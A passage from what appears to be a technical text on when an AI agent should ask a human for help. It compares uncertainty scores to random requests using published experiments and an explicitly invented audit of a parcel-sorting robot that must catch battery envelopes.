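The final test is to run the whole agent with a mentor and count requests, wrong actions and missed hazards. These counts should be compared with those of an agent that asks just as often but at random. If a robot asks about 5 percent of all parcels and catches 5 percent of battery envelopes, its score is no better than chance at picking them out.

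Few published experiments make this comparison, and those that do give mixed results. In the CoinRun experiment, no score clearly beat asking for help at random, and Danesh and colleagues found no single method that was best in all their environments.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a clearer success on a medical dataset of about 750 cases. The task was to predict how much each infant would benefit from a programme and to refer some cases to an expert. DUE's typical error on the remaining cases was 0.91 when it referred 10 percent at random and 0.48 when it referred the most uncertain 10 percent. The same change reduced the error of an ensemble of five networks from 1.14 to 0.76. In a harder version with shifted data and half of the cases referred, DUE's error fell from 1.63 to 1.05. These results support using uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, but the score comes from a Gaussian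 process, the referral rate was fixed in advance, and the model didn't learn from the expert.

Active learning adds that last element. A model repeatedly chooses which examples to have labelled and then retrains, so the experiment measures whether its requests are useful, but not whether it avoids harm in the meantime. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. DDU reached 90 percent accuracy with 160 labels, while a model that asked about the digits with the highest entropy needed 245. When the pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels, but the entropy-based model never got much beyond 50 percent because it asked about digits that no label could clarify.

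On some other data, density was a poor guide to which examples to label. Hofman and colleagues started each model with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more in each round. On one table of numerical data, DDU's average accuracy over the rounds was 69 percent when examples were chosen by density and 84 percent when they were chosen by total uncertainty. A plain network with randomly chosen examples reached 88 percent. On CIFAR-10, DDU with density did slightly better than the plain network with random examples, 81 percent to 79 percent. They suggest that examples near the boundary between classes are often the most informative, and those needn't be unusual.

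Novelty is also the wrong signal when the instruction is the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions that they should have questioned or declined. One was to move "the wooden block" when the image showed several. Such a scene can look completely familiar. The best planner abstained in 39.0 percent of cases. One built specifically for robots abstained in 16.5 percent, which rose to 93.6 percent with better prompts. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that never acted would score 100 percent. An operator would also want to know how often the improved planner questions clear instructions.

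A request test can expose a blind spot only if the test parcels include the hazard that the score misses. Occasional random requests continue the search after deployment by restoring a supply of labels for parcels that score below the threshold. If the robot asks about a random 1 percent of parcels, it will get its first answer about a battery envelope at the 100th such envelope, on average. It may have misrouted the previous 99, so random requests don't protect against the first fire.

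### A worked audit of the parcel robot

*All measurements in this audit are invented for illustration.* The robot has a frozen network and a DDU score with the threshold at the 99th percentile. Its engineers make 60 harmless test envelopes, ten for each of six small printed marks. They may use three of the marks to improve the system, and they hold back the other three, including the battery mark, to check it. They hold back the battery mark instead of training the robot on it because they also want to know how the robot handles marks that nobody thought to test.

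Two photographs of the same unmarked envelope typically have features 0.8 apart, and adding a mark moves the features by only 0.9. The network has nearly discarded the marks, so the engineers retrain it to reconstruct its images as well as choose a chute. The held-back marks now move the features by 9 on average and by at least 6, while repeat photographs stay within 1.5 of each other. A distance threshold of 3 separates the two.

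**Data growth.** Battery envelopes lie ten standard deviations from the ordinary mean, as in the earlier example. The engineers refit a single Gaussian to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parcels, with one battery envelope per thousand. The envelope's squared distance is 91 every time, above the threshold of 23, so the robot would keep asking about these envelopes however much data it had. The envelope's leverage falls from 0.092 to 0.0009, but it falls almost as far when the engineers remove the envelopes from the data. They reject both scores and instead measure the distance to the nearest parcel that the operator sent to the proposed chute. For the hazard chute, this distance stays above 3 until the operator has sent a marked envelope there, and then drops to about 0.8.

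Without asking for help, the robot misroutes 80 of 10,000 labelled parcels, mostly because of smeared addresses. The engineers want wrong actions on at most 0.5 percent of parcels, so the conformal rule allows at most 49 errors in this log. To meet that limit, the robot would have to ask for help on about 3,500 parcels with density as the score, about 3,900 with a random score, and 300 with the classifier's highest probability. The engineers therefore add a conformal threshold on that probability to the distance rule. The same threshold allows wrong actions on 1.4 percent of parcels recorded in the rain, so they calibrate a separate one for wet days.

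The engineers replay 100,000 parcels in dry conditions, including 100 dummy battery envelopes, and use the known labels as the operator's answers. The repaired agent also asks the operator about a random 1 percent of parcels.

| Result of the replay (illustrative) | Original density trigger | Random requests, same rate | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about ordinary parcels | 999 | 999 | 8,300 |
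| Operator's time at ten seconds each | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 23 hours |
| Ordinary parcels misrouted | 790 | 791 | 470 |
| Battery envelopes misrouted | 99 | 99 | 0 |

The original trigger did no better than chance, although its false-alarm rate was exactly as planned. The repaired agent takes eight times as much of the operator's time. About half of its requests concerned parcels with no similar precedent, and these fell during the replay from 1,500 in the first 10,000 parcels to 150 in the last 10,000. Requests about doubtful addresses and random requests stayed at 4 percent.

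Zero misrouted envelopes out of 100 is weak evidence that the robot's misrouting rate is very low. Even if the envelopes were independent trials, a true rate of 3 percent would produce this result about one time in 20, and at that rate the robot would misroute about 30 of the 1,000 envelopes in a full run. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test envelopes without a mistake. If one misrouted battery can burn down the warehouse, the engineers can't get the assurance they need from replays. They have to argue from the distance condition, and their evidence for that condition is six marks on 60 envelopes.
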